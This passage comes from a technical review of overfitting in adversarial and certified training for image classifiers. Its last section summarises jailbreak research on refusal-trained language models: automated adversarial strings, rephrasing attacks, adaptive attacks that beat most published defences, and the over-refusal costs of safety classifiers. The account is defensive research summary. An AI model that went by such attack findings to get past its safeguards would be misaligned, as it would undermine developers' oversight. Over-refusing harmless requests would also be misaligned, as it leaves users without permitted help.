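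That conclusion rules out having too many weights as the only cause of robust overfitting. Otherwise, narrower networks should have avoided it and the widest should have overfitted most, but the rise was slightly smaller at a width factor of 20 than at 10.

### Weight penalties, altered images and unlabelled data

Among other remedies for overfitting, the simplest is to penalise large weights, as support vector machines do. An ℓ1 penalty adds up the weights' absolute values, and an ℓ2 penalty adds up their squares. Cutout and mixup change the training images instead. Cutout blanks out a random square in each image, and mixup blends two images and their labels, so a picture might be 70% cat and 30% ship.

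Rice and colleagues also tried robust self-training, with 500,000 unlabelled photographs supplying half of every training batch.

Rice, Wong and Kolter tested each method on a ResNet-18 at several strengths. The table shows the best setting for each, which gives these methods an advantage in the comparison with early stopping.

| Method | Best robust error | Final robust error | Final clean error |
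|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with a validation set | 46.7% | 46.9% | 18.2% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 15.9% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% or 51.4% | 15.7% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| Unlabelled data | 40.2% | 47.1% | 23.0% |

None of the other methods matched early stopping at the end of training. Weak penalties, for example, did not prevent robust overfitting, and strong ones prevented it only by keeping the network from fitting the training data well, so that training and test error were equally high.

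The paper's figures for the ℓ2 penalty contain errors. The main table lists the rise in error as 55.2 points, which repeats the final error, instead of 8.8 (55.2 minus 46.4). An expanded table in the appendix gives the rise as 8.8 points but the final error as 51.4%, which is also inconsistent. The text describes the ℓ2 penalty as the better of the two, which fits a final error of 51.4% but not 55.2%, since the ℓ1 penalty ended at 53.0%. With either figure, the ℓ2 penalty did worse than early stopping.

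Cutout reduced the rise to about two points without lowering the best robust error. With mixup, robust error fluctuated but tended to fall throughout training, so mixup prevents some robust overfitting. But the resulting network was not much more robust, and its final clean error was five points higher than with early stopping.

Early stopping has a drawback too. It left the ResNet-18 with a clean error of 18.2%, up to 2.5 points higher than that of the networks trained to the end with a penalty or cutout. This is easy to miss on the wide network, where clean error hardly changed after the best checkpoint.

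Only the combination of early stopping and unlabelled data clearly improved on early stopping alone. Its best checkpoint had a robust error of 40.2%, more than six points below any other in the table. Rice and colleagues attribute the gap between this and the final 47.1% mostly to noise, not overfitting. Even late in training, the robust error fluctuated over a range of almost ten points, while its smoothed curve was nearly flat. With that much fluctuation, a checkpoint can be far better than average by chance, so the 40.2% probably overstates how well the method works.

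### What remains open about the cause

The rise in robust test error appears across datasets, norms, schedules and network sizes, so a peculiarity of any one of them can't explain it. A weak training attack can't explain it either, because the error rises under the same attack used in training. In catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, a stronger attack succeeds even on the training images.

These measurements do not establish that worst-case training causes the overfitting. Rice and colleagues relied on earlier studies to claim that normal training rarely overfits this way, and did not report results for normally trained networks with the same designs and schedules. They also did not vary the perturbation radius with everything else fixed, which would show whether the overfitting worsens as training moves further from normal. The results with unlabelled images suggest that a shortage of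 data contributes, but if that were the whole explanation, normal training on the same 50,000 images should suffer too. Rice and colleagues wrote that neither classical statistics nor modern deep learning fully explained their findings.

### The size of the effect in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary adversarial training still overfits. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with settings from a widely used collection of training tricks. At a radius of 8/255, the network was most robust after 108 epochs, and its robust error had risen by 5.3 points by the end of training.

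They also varied the radius. The rise was small at 2/255 and grew as the radius increased to 8/255, as one would expect if worst-case training contributes to the effect. At larger radii, the rise became smaller again:

| Radius | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise (points) | Rise as a share of the best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 52.2% | 57.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 61.3% | 65.9% | 4.6 | 12% |
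| 16/255 | 68.7% | 71.9% | 3.2 | 10% |

Wei and colleagues take the smaller rise as a sign that robust overfitting weakens at large radii, and attribute this to the kinds of features the network learns. The last column suggests a simpler explanation. At 16/255 the best network withstands attacks on fewer than a third of the images, so it has less robustness to lose, and it loses about the same proportion of it as the network trained at 8/255.

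The optimiser matters too. Most adversarial training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights along the gradient computed on a small batch of images. AdamW adjusts each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the update so that no direction dominates. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on a ResNet-18 over 100 passes through the training data, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

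| Optimiser | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise (points) | Clean error, best to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 54.19% | 58.27% | 4.1 | 21.40% to 17.63% |
| AdamW | 60.36% | 61.37% | 1.0 | 34.82% to 30.78% |
| Muon | 56.14% | 56.32% | 0.2 | 21.96% to 14.26% |

With Muon, the second half of training cut clean error by almost eight points and barely reduced robustness. AdamW's robust error also rose only slightly, but its network was the least robust of the three at both checkpoints, so a small rise does not by itself indicate good training. Early-stopped SGD still had the lowest robust error. When Yan and colleagues trained against a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, ℓ∞ robust error rose by 5.1 points with SGD, 4.1 with AdamW and 1.1 with Muon. AdamW's apparent resistance to robust overfitting thus depended on the threat model, while Muon's mostly persisted under the mixed attacks.

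Some newer training methods have almost eliminated the effect. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two of them, ReBAT and RPAT++, on a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. Between the best checkpoint and the last, robust error rose from 49.28% to 49.30% with ReBAT and from 49.00% to 49.29% with RPAT++. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), robustness still peaks just after the first learning-rate cut and then declines with PGD training and TRADES, but BETA-AT, which gives the attacker and the network different objectives, ends about as robust as it was at its best.

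Early stopping has become routine among researchers who use more conventional methods. For example, when Brooks and colleagues compared DyART with simpler margin losses, they attacked a validation set with PGD after every pass and used the results to decide when to stop.

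## Certified training: accuracy lost to loose bounds, and whether it overfits

Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and it overfits. Wong and Kolter's certified training minimises an upper bound on the same loss, and most of the evidence suggests that the resulting networks underfit. One would expect them to overfit too if the worst-case objective itself caused robust overfitting. An underfitted network does badly even on its training data, so the gap between training and test error can be small even when both are high.

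### Learning curves and network size

Wong and Kolter plotted certified loss and error on training and test data for four datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, they saw no overfitting in 100 passes through the data, and they suspected the network was too small to do better. On SVHN, they raised the training radius gradually to 0.01 over the first 50 passes. The certified test error at a radius of 0.01 fell until the training radius reached 0.01, and they concluded this task needed a larger network too. On HAR, more layers did not help.

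MNIST did show a gap between training and test error. Wong and colleagues found that random projections made it smaller, and suggested that the noise in the estimated bound forces the network to generalise. But the small network's certified test error was higher with 50 projections (4.99%) than with the exact bound (4.48%).

They also trained MNIST networks of different widths at a radius of 0.1:

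| Width factor | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27% | 6.51% |
| 2 | 1.55% | 5.46% |
| 4 | 1.33% | 4.94% |
| 8 | 1.32% | 4.79% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 5.27% |

Wong and colleagues attribute the rise at the largest width to overfitting. The rise is 48 digits out of 10,000, and they give only one result per width, so chance may explain part of it. It also differs from robust overfitting, in which a single network's error rises as training continues.

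On CIFAR-10, the effect of size depended on the radius:

| Network | Hidden units | Clean error, 2/255 | Certified error, 2/255 | Clean error, 8/255 | Certified error, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,244 | 38.91% | 52.75% | 72.24% | 79.25% |
| Large | 62,464 | 31.28% | 46.59% | 80.56% | 83.43% |
| Residual | 107,496 | 31.72% | 46.11% | 71.33% | 78.22% |

At 2/255, the large network was six to eight points better than the small one, which fits Wong and Kolter's suspicion that their first networks were too small. At 8/255, it was worse on both measures. Overfitting is unlikely to be the reason, because a network that had memorised the training photographs would probably classify far more than a fifth of new ones correctly. A lack of capacity can't be the reason either, because the large network has ten times as many hidden units as the small one.

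### Why minimising an upper bound can cause underfitting

Wong and colleagues call their networks over-regularised because the penalty on the weights leaves much of the networks' capacity unused. In the last hidden layer of the certified MNIST network, about 90 of the 100 units were inactive for every permitted change to a typical training image, so about ten were left to distinguish that image from other digits.

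Training can tighten a loose bound by switching off uncertain ReLUs, even if the network needed those units to separate the classes. A loose bound can also impose conditions that no classifier could meet. In the earlier example with a cat at 0 on a line, a dog at 3 and $\epsilon$ equal to 1, any boundary between 1 and 2 protects both. If the bound is so loose that certifying a radius of 1 requires a true radius of 1.6, the boundary would have to be above 1.6 for the cat and below 1.4 for the dog, which is impossible. De Bartolomeis and colleagues compare this to noise in the training data, because the loss rewards the label "cat" in places where "dog" is correct. Training may then make the logits nearly equal everywhere, which avoids large losses but discards information.

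Underfitting of this kind would also hide robust overfitting. Test error can rise while training loss falls only if the network can still fit its training images more closely. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, strong weight penalties prevented robust overfitting only by keeping the network from fitting the training data well. If the certified loss has the same effect, the lack of overfitting on Fashion-MNIST does not show that the worst-case objective is harmless.

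### Certified and adversarial training compared

De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared adversarial training with four certified methods, including Wong and Kolter's. They tested all the networks with AutoAttack, so images that are robust but hard to certify do not count against the certified networks. The table shows how far the best certified method fell behind adversarial training. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

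| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius | Gap in clean error | Gap in robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.75 | up to 2 points | 6 points (ℓ2 only) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 36/255 | up to 25 points | up to 15 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 5/255 | up to 35 points | up to 20 points |

These are large losses at small radii. The usual ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10 is four times as large. De Bartolomeis and colleagues do not mention early stopping, so robust overfitting may have made their adversarially trained networks worse. If it did, the true gaps in robust error would be slightly larger.

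On MNIST with an ℓ∞ limit, the best certified method had a lower robust error than adversarial training, possibly because certified training covers attacks that PGD can miss. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 that withstood 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points at a radius of 0.1. An exhaustive search still found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a 2.

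### Three factors that widen the gap

De Bartolomeis and colleagues varied the shape of the attacker's region, the perturbation radius and the distance between the classes to find out when certified training falls furthest behind. They used CIFAR-10 and an artificial dataset of two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, with one class on each sphere. They call the distance between the spheres the implicit margin. The network for the spheres had one hidden layer of 100 units, and Wong and Kolter's method represented certified training.

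The shape matters because some changes lead towards the other class more directly than others. Let $s(x,y)$ be the direction of the shortest path, with length 1, from an input to the boundary of the best possible robust classifier. The alignment of a threat model is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta}\; \frac{s(x,y)\cdot\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}\right]$$

where the maximum covers all the changes that the attacker may make. A value of 1 means that the attacker can always move straight towards the boundary.

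They varied the alignment by letting the attacker move only along $k$ random orthogonal directions, one at a time. In ten dimensions, the average alignment is about 0.26 with one direction and 0.61 with all ten. As they added directions, the gap between certified and adversarial training on the spheres grew to 25 points in clean error and 45 in robust error. On CIFAR-10, it grew to 15 points in clean error and 5 in robust error.

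This experiment is particularly informative because the worst change along a few lines is easy to find. In the CIFAR-10 version, adversarial training solved the inner problem almost exactly, so both methods optimised nearly the same objective and differed mainly in the looseness of the certified bound.

The gap also grew steadily with the perturbation radius on both datasets under the usual ℓ2 limit. Bringing the spheres closer together at a fixed radius of 4 widened the gap to as much as 30 points in clean error and 35 in robust error. De Bartolomeis and colleagues could not change the separation between classes on CIFAR-10, so the evidence that separation matters comes only from the spheres.

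They also argue that a shortage of data does not explain the failure on the spheres, because 500 training points are plentiful in ten dimensions. The number alone does not prove this, but adversarial training did much better with the same 500 points, so they contained enough information for a better classifier. A robust classifier also exists, because when the spheres are 20 apart, a boundary halfway between them is 10 away from every point, twice the radius of 5 in the experiment with restricted directions.

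All three factors may act through uncertain ReLUs. De Bartolomeis and colleagues proposed this explanation but could not test it directly. The number of uncertain ReLUs also rose with alignment.

### The paradox of certified training

If looseness causes the loss of accuracy, a tighter bound should train a better network. In many experiments, the opposite happened. Interval bound propagation (IBP) trains with interval arithmetic, which keeps only a range for each unit. For a range with centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$, a layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ gives

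$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with zero. The whole calculation takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network.

Gowal and colleagues showed that a network can adapt during training until its interval bounds are tight. Wong and Kolter had called such bounds "essentially vacuous" for networks with several layers, which was fair for the random network they tested. Gowal and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of the clean loss and the certified loss. They started with only the clean loss and a radius of zero, then gradually increased the radius and raised the weight on the certified loss to one half.

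On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this reduced the certified error from Wong and colleagues' 78.22% to 67.96%. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the error fell from 3.67% to 2.23%. Gowal and colleagues calculated their errors with an exact solver when it finished within ten minutes, so looseness in the final test had less effect on the results. But their method also needed little enough computation to allow larger networks and more tuning, which may explain some of the improvement.

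Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, removed this advantage by training the same network with five different bounds. hBox uses intervals for uncertain ReLUs and treats the others exactly. CROWN resembles Wong and Kolter's bound but chooses the lower edge of each ReLU's region according to the range of its inputs. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final bound. Tightness in the table is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius for a normally trained MNIST network, so higher values mean tighter bounds.

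| Training bound | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | ran out of memory |

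The loosest bound gave the best result on both datasets. Jovanović and colleagues also prove that IBP could not beat hBox if training always found the best weights. hBox is strictly tighter, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies on any given network. The best network for IBP would therefore score at least as well under hBox. Since hBox did worse, the optimiser must have missed better weights for hBox.

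### Continuity and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure to two properties of the bounds. One is discontinuity, which means that a bound can jump when a weight changes slightly. They give an example with two identical hidden units, $h_1 = h_2 = \max(0, x + w)$, where the attacker can choose any $x$ from −1 to 1. The output $h_2 - h_1$ is always zero. While $w$ is between −1 and 1, both units can be active or inactive, depending on $x$. hBox treats them separately, so its lower bound on the output is $-(1+w)$, which is −1.9 at $w = 0.9$. Once $w$ reaches 1, both units are always active and the bound jumps to the correct value of zero. Just before the jump, following the gradient reduces $w$, moving it away from the better solution.

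Wong and Kolter's bound changes continuously with the weights, because the slope $u/(u-\ell)$ approaches 1 or 0 smoothly as a ReLU becomes stable. But it has high sensitivity, meaning it can depend on the weights in a very complicated way. If training shifts the first layer's weights by $\delta$ along the gradient, an interval bound is piecewise linear in $\delta$. Wong and Kolter's bound is a ratio of two polynomials in $\delta$, because the slopes contain divisions and each layer multiplies the slopes of earlier ones. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the degree can be as high as 60,000 in the worst case. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

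The best test of the continuity explanation is an experiment that loosened interval bounds. One version widened every range by a fixed amount. Others widened the ranges by at most that amount, with jumps that made the bounds discontinuous but tighter. On MNIST, with a maximum widening of 1 at each end, the continuous version certified 80.0% of images. A version with few jumps certified 81.8%, and one with very many certified 57.0%, although the latter's results varied a lot between runs. The benefit of tighter bounds therefore outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but not from very many.

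Continuity and sensitivity help explain why tighter bounds seldom beat IBP, but they do not predict how the tighter bounds rank among themselves. CROWN-IBP (R) is both discontinuous and sensitive, yet on CIFAR-10 it beat hBox and Wong and Kolter's bound, each of which has only one of these faults. On a fully connected network for Fashion-MNIST, it also beat IBP slightly, 41.1% to 40.4%.

Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but removing one fault usually created another, and none of the repaired bounds beat IBP. They mention another explanation from earlier work, that tighter bounds over-regularise the network. The two explanations are compatible, since an optimiser that gets stuck may leave the network underfitted.

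### Where tighter bounds still win

The paradox does not hold at small radii or with an ℓ2 limit. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that Wong and Kolter's method beat all the other certified methods they tried. It also did best against ℓ2 attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, while the interval methods did worst.

The small-radius result fits the sensitivity explanation, because fewer ReLUs are uncertain when the radius is small, so the complicated slopes appear in fewer places. The ℓ2 result probably has a different cause. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit must divide one budget among all the input values and cannot push every hidden unit to its extreme at once. Interval arithmetic ignores this because it bounds each unit separately.

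*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that training with linear relaxations, the family that includes Wong and Kolter's bound, consistently does worse than IBP. This claim fits the results at 8/255 well, but it is too strong given these exceptions.

### Moving closer to adversarial training

Later methods keep interval bounds but reduce their influence. The full CROWN-IBP method starts with a tighter bound on the logits and gradually replaces it with the interval bound during training. Jovanović and colleagues say it often beats plain IBP, and they treat it separately from the single bounds in their table.

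SABR, which Mark Müller and colleagues published in 2023, first runs an attack and then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the attacked image. The box covers part of the attacker's region, so the loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The guarantee comes from a separate, more precise verification after training. MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, adds the two kinds of loss:

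$$L = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \rho\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

Setting $\rho = 1$ gives interval training, and $\rho = 0$ gives ordinary adversarial training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that earlier certified methods over-regularised their networks, and that all the leading ones now combine adversarial training with IBP in some way.

Relying less on loose bounds has improved both clean and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Wong and colleagues' residual network had 68.3% clean and 53.9% certified accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP each reached about 80% clean and 63% certified. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 28.7% to about 53%, and certified accuracy from 21.8% to about 35%. Both are still far below the results of the best RobustBench network trained without additional images, which has 86.1% clean accuracy and 58.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack,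 though its robustness is not certified.

As these methods move closer to adversarial training, they could start to overfit in the same way. With $\rho = 0$, MTL-IBP is adversarial training, in which Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting, so overfitting should return at some small value of $\rho$ unless even a slight interval penalty prevents it. Interval training may also have a generalisation gap. Gowal and colleagues found that networks generalised better when trained at a larger radius than the one used for testing.

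The accuracy of a finished network cannot show whether its test error rose during training. Such a rise would be hard to see at 2/255 anyway, because Wei and colleagues found only a small one at that radius even with ordinary adversarial training. A clearer test would be to lower $\rho$ step by step at 8/255 and compare the best and final checkpoints each time. If robust test error rose only when the certified loss on training images became low, that would suggest certified training had avoided robust overfitting by underfitting.

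## Fitting the attack instead of becoming robust

In robust overfitting, a network still resists attacks on its training images but does worse on new ones. Researchers also use "overfitting" for two failures that involve new attacks. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained with a weak attack suddenly loses all resistance to stronger attacks within the same perturbation radius. A network can also overfit to one threat model, becoming robust within the limits used in training but remaining vulnerable to changes outside them.

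### The collapse of single-step training

FGSM needs one gradient per attack, so training with it takes about twice as long as normal training. Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several versions of this attack at a radius of 8/255. They tested each network with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points.

| Training attack | Clean error | Robust error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
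| FGSM from the unchanged image | 14.82% | 100.00% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 28.86% | 61.14% | 8 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 14.68% | 55.99% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 16.19% | 53.94% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 13.95% | 100.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with seven steps | 17.54% | 49.31% | 69 minutes |

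Plain FGSM training works for a while, but then, within a pass or two through the data, robust error under PGD jumps to 100% while error under FGSM falls. The collapse also affects the training images, so running a five-step PGD attack on a single training batch after each pass is enough to detect it. The same check would miss robust overfitting. Stopping before the collapse preserves some robustness but leaves clean error about twice as high.

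A simple remedy is to start the attack from a random change inside the radius, as PGD does. Training against this attack produces real robustness, at least on small networks. An exact verifier found 96.8% of MNIST test digits robust at a radius of 0.1 after such training, and 96.7% after PGD training.

### Why a random start helps

FGSM started from the unchanged image moves almost every colour value by exactly ε, up or down. Wong and colleagues suggested that the network learns to resist only these extreme changes, and that a random start helps by adding intermediate ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by modifying PGD training to use only extreme changes as well. Robust error was 49.4%, against 49.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the intermediate changes are not necessary.

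They argue that a random start helps because it makes the total change shorter. For an image with $d$ colour values and a step of size $\alpha$, the average squared ℓ2 length is

$$d\left(\frac{\epsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}\right)$$

With a radius of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, this is as long as a plain FGSM change of about 7/255. With a step of 16/255, it is as long as a plain FGSM change of 8/255, and training collapses again, as the table shows. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should therefore work about as well as a random start. With early stopping, the robust errors were indeed close, at 54.7% and 54.4%, compared with 63.7% for FGSM with the full step.

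With a shorter step, the problem still occurs, but at a larger radius. The random start let training work up to a radius of 9/255 instead of 6/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

### Local non-linearity

FGSM takes a single step, which finds the highest loss in the region if the loss is linear there. Suppose the loss isn't linear and, along the direction of the step, is 1.0 at the image, 3.0 halfway to the edge of the region and 0.5 at the edge. FGSM steps to the edge and finds 0.5, while an attack with smaller steps finds 3.0. Training with FGSM then does nothing to reduce the high loss at the halfway point.

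Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured linearity by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point $x + \eta$ within the radius:

$$\text{gradient alignment} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,y),\; \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

A value of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. In their FGSM run at 8/255, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 around the 23rd pass. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

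The collapse also happened in a shallow network with one layer of four filters, one of which had turned into an edge detector that amplifies small amounts of noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the collapse could not be traced to particular filters.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on one minus the alignment. It prevented the collapse even at a radius of 32/255, but made training about three times as slow as with FGSM. GradAlign does not cure robust overfitting, since training for more than 30 passes still made the network slightly less robust on test images. This is good evidence that the two failures are separate. (Single-step attacks are not the only ones at risk, because training with two PGD steps also collapsed at large radii.)

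### Newer remedies and explanations

Later methods try to keep the loss smooth with less computation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) adds noise to the image itself and reports that this prevents the collapse by making the loss more linear. *SORA* (2026) reports that some other methods adjust the step size, in one case separately for each image.

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and change the loss. If an attack changes the logits by $\Delta$, they minimise

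$$\ell(f(x)) + \Delta^\top \nabla_f\, \ell(f(x)) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|\Delta\|_2^2$$

which is never lower than the loss on the attacked image. Suppose the logits for two classes are (2, 0) and the first class is correct. An attack that changes them to (1, 1) gives an ordinary loss of 0.69 and a bound of 0.87. If the "attack" instead makes the image easier and changes the logits to (6, 0), the ordinary loss is almost zero but the bound is 3.65. The new loss therefore penalises the pattern seen after a collapse, in which FGSM images become easier than clean ones. It covers only the change that the attack found, however, so it does not certify anything.

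Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches during the collapse. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, robust error under a ten-step PGD attack rose from 56% to 89%, while clean error fell from 27% to 20%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about three quarters of the robustness. Pan concludes that nothing in the training loss pushes the weights back.

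That conclusion may depend on the set-up. Pan's training used label smoothing, which trains the network towards less than full confidence. This keeps the loss above roughly 1.4 however well the network does, so percentage changes in the loss look small. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy under the training attack doubled during the collapse, which suggests that the collapse lowered the training loss.

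Images with the smallest logit margins before the collapse tended to lose their robustness first, and images lost robustness in a similar order in an independent run.

Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on a validation set falls more than eight points below its best value. It also penalises the difference between clean and attacked logits. Two of four runs collapsed without resets and none of four did with them, though Pan notes that four runs cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 53%. The method reached a robust error of 49.55% under AutoAttack, almost the same as PGD training with averaged weights (49.51%), in about half the time. The reset cannot rescue plain FGSM training, because the average drifts there too.

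Some researchers see a common mechanism behind the different kinds of overfitting. Wei and colleagues report that networks lose features shared by several classes in both robust and catastrophic overfitting. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that networks memorise particular training patterns too strongly in robust, catastrophic and ordinary overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a chosen output. These accounts may all be right, but the failures still need different remedies, because a stronger training attack prevents catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting.

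### One radius and one score

Training against a strong attack can still leave a network robust only to the kind of change it was trained on. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, made this objection early, starting from linear classifiers. For a linear classifier, worst-case training subtracts the same ε from every example's distance to the boundary. With ε = 0.25, an example at a distance of 0.6 is treated as if it were at 0.35, and one at 0.1 is treated as a mistake.

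These distances change as the classifier learns, but the radius does not. Once the boundary is nearly right, the worst changes to some digits make them look like the other digit, yet the classifier is still trained to give them their original label. Galloway and colleagues conclude that the radius should at least shrink during training, and ideally differ between examples, as it does in MMA.

They preferred weight decay, the penalty on large weights used in support vector machines. It makes the loss fall more gradually with distance and does not shift any example across the boundary. They tested it on a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s in MNIST, using FGSM with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25. Their baseline was an earlier result by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, obtained without weight decay.

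| Training | Clean error | Robust error (FGSM) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (baseline) | 1.6% | 99% |
| Weight decay | 4% | 59% |
| FGSM | about 4% | about 29% |

Weight decay lowered the robust error by 40 points and raised the clean error by 2.4 points. Galloway and colleagues set the starting weights to the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, which alone produced most of the improvement. But training from random weights with a stronger penalty gave a similar result, with a robust error of 64%.

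FGSM training protected classifiers against FGSM much better than weight decay did. Galloway and colleagues then attacked the same classifiers by turning a few pixels fully white, which breaks the ℓ∞ limit but leaves most of the image unchanged. About 20 pixels were enough to reduce the FGSM-trained classifier's accuracy to chance. The normal classifier resisted this attack, and the one with weight decay resisted both attacks fairly well. Galloway and colleagues warn that comparing defences by a single score rewards overfitting to a particular threat model.

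The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM training, because the pixels seem to have been chosen by looking at the weights of classifiers like the FGSM-trained one. Pixels chosen to hurt the other classifiers might have hurt them more. The warning against relying on a single score is still sound, since the FGSM error alone did not reveal this weakness.

The evidence from CIFAR-10 is less favourable to their case. When they randomly swapped 26% of the colour values, a small network with weight decay had an error of 36.9%, compared with 68.3% for Mądry and colleagues' network. But the small network had also been trained with PGD, so the experiment does not compare weight decay with adversarial training. A normally trained network of the same design as Mądry and colleagues' had an error of 84.6%, so on real photographs, training against one kind of change gave some protection against a very different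 kind.

### Training on several threat models at once

The obvious reply is to include more kinds of change in training. If $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_K$ are the threat models, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{k} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta_k} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The simplest version runs one attack for each threat model and trains on whichever does the most damage, so the attacks for three threat models take about three times as much computation as for one.

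In 2019, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh trained networks on several threat models at once and found that none was as robust to each threat model as a network trained on that one alone. On MNIST, accuracy against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together was only about 50%, partly because the networks learned to mask their gradients. They also proved that, in a simple statistical model, gaining robustness to one kind of change must mean losing robustness to another.

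Pratyush Maini, Wong and Kolter did better the same year by training against an attack that tries a change under each of the three norms at every step and keeps the most damaging one. On CIFAR-10, one network reached about 47% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, 65% against ℓ2 and 53% against ℓ1. A single network can therefore resist attacks in several norms reasonably well, but its designers still have to list the threat models in advance.

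### Language models trained to refuse

Possible attacks are much harder to list for language models. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and attackers look for wordings that get an answer anyway. Adversarial training finds such wordings and teaches the model to refuse them. A faster version, latent adversarial training, makes small changes to the model's internal activations instead of its text. Activations are lists of numbers, so PGD works on them much as it does on images.

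Both versions need a second loss term that rewards helpful answers to harmless requests. Otherwise a model could become perfectly robust by refusing everything.

A model can learn to resist the attack used in its training and remain vulnerable to others. In a 2024 experiment, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model against an automated search for hostile strings of text. That attack then succeeded on about 6% of harmful requests, but an attack that used a second language model to rephrase the request succeeded on about 60%.

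Training on more varied attacks helps. In 2025, Csaba Dékány and colleagues combined reworded requests with changes to the model's internal word representations in training. They counted a request as a failure if any of several attacks succeeded. With their method, fewer than 20% of requests failed, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences.

Attacks adapted to a defence do far better than fixed attacks. Later in 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences, some of which rely on training the model. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported failure rates near zero for most of them.

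Training on activations has a similar weakness. Alexandra Abbas and colleagues reported in 2025 that latent adversarial training made a model more resistant to an internal attack computed from another model, but more vulnerable to one computed from its own activations.

The lowest reported refusal rates on harmless requests come from separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In 2025, Anthropic reported that such classifiers, trained on a wide range of generated attacks, reduced the success rate of test attacks from 86% to 4.4% while increasing refusals of ordinary user requests by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier version had resisted attacks well but refused far too many harmless requests. A 2026 version that also uses the model's activations refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

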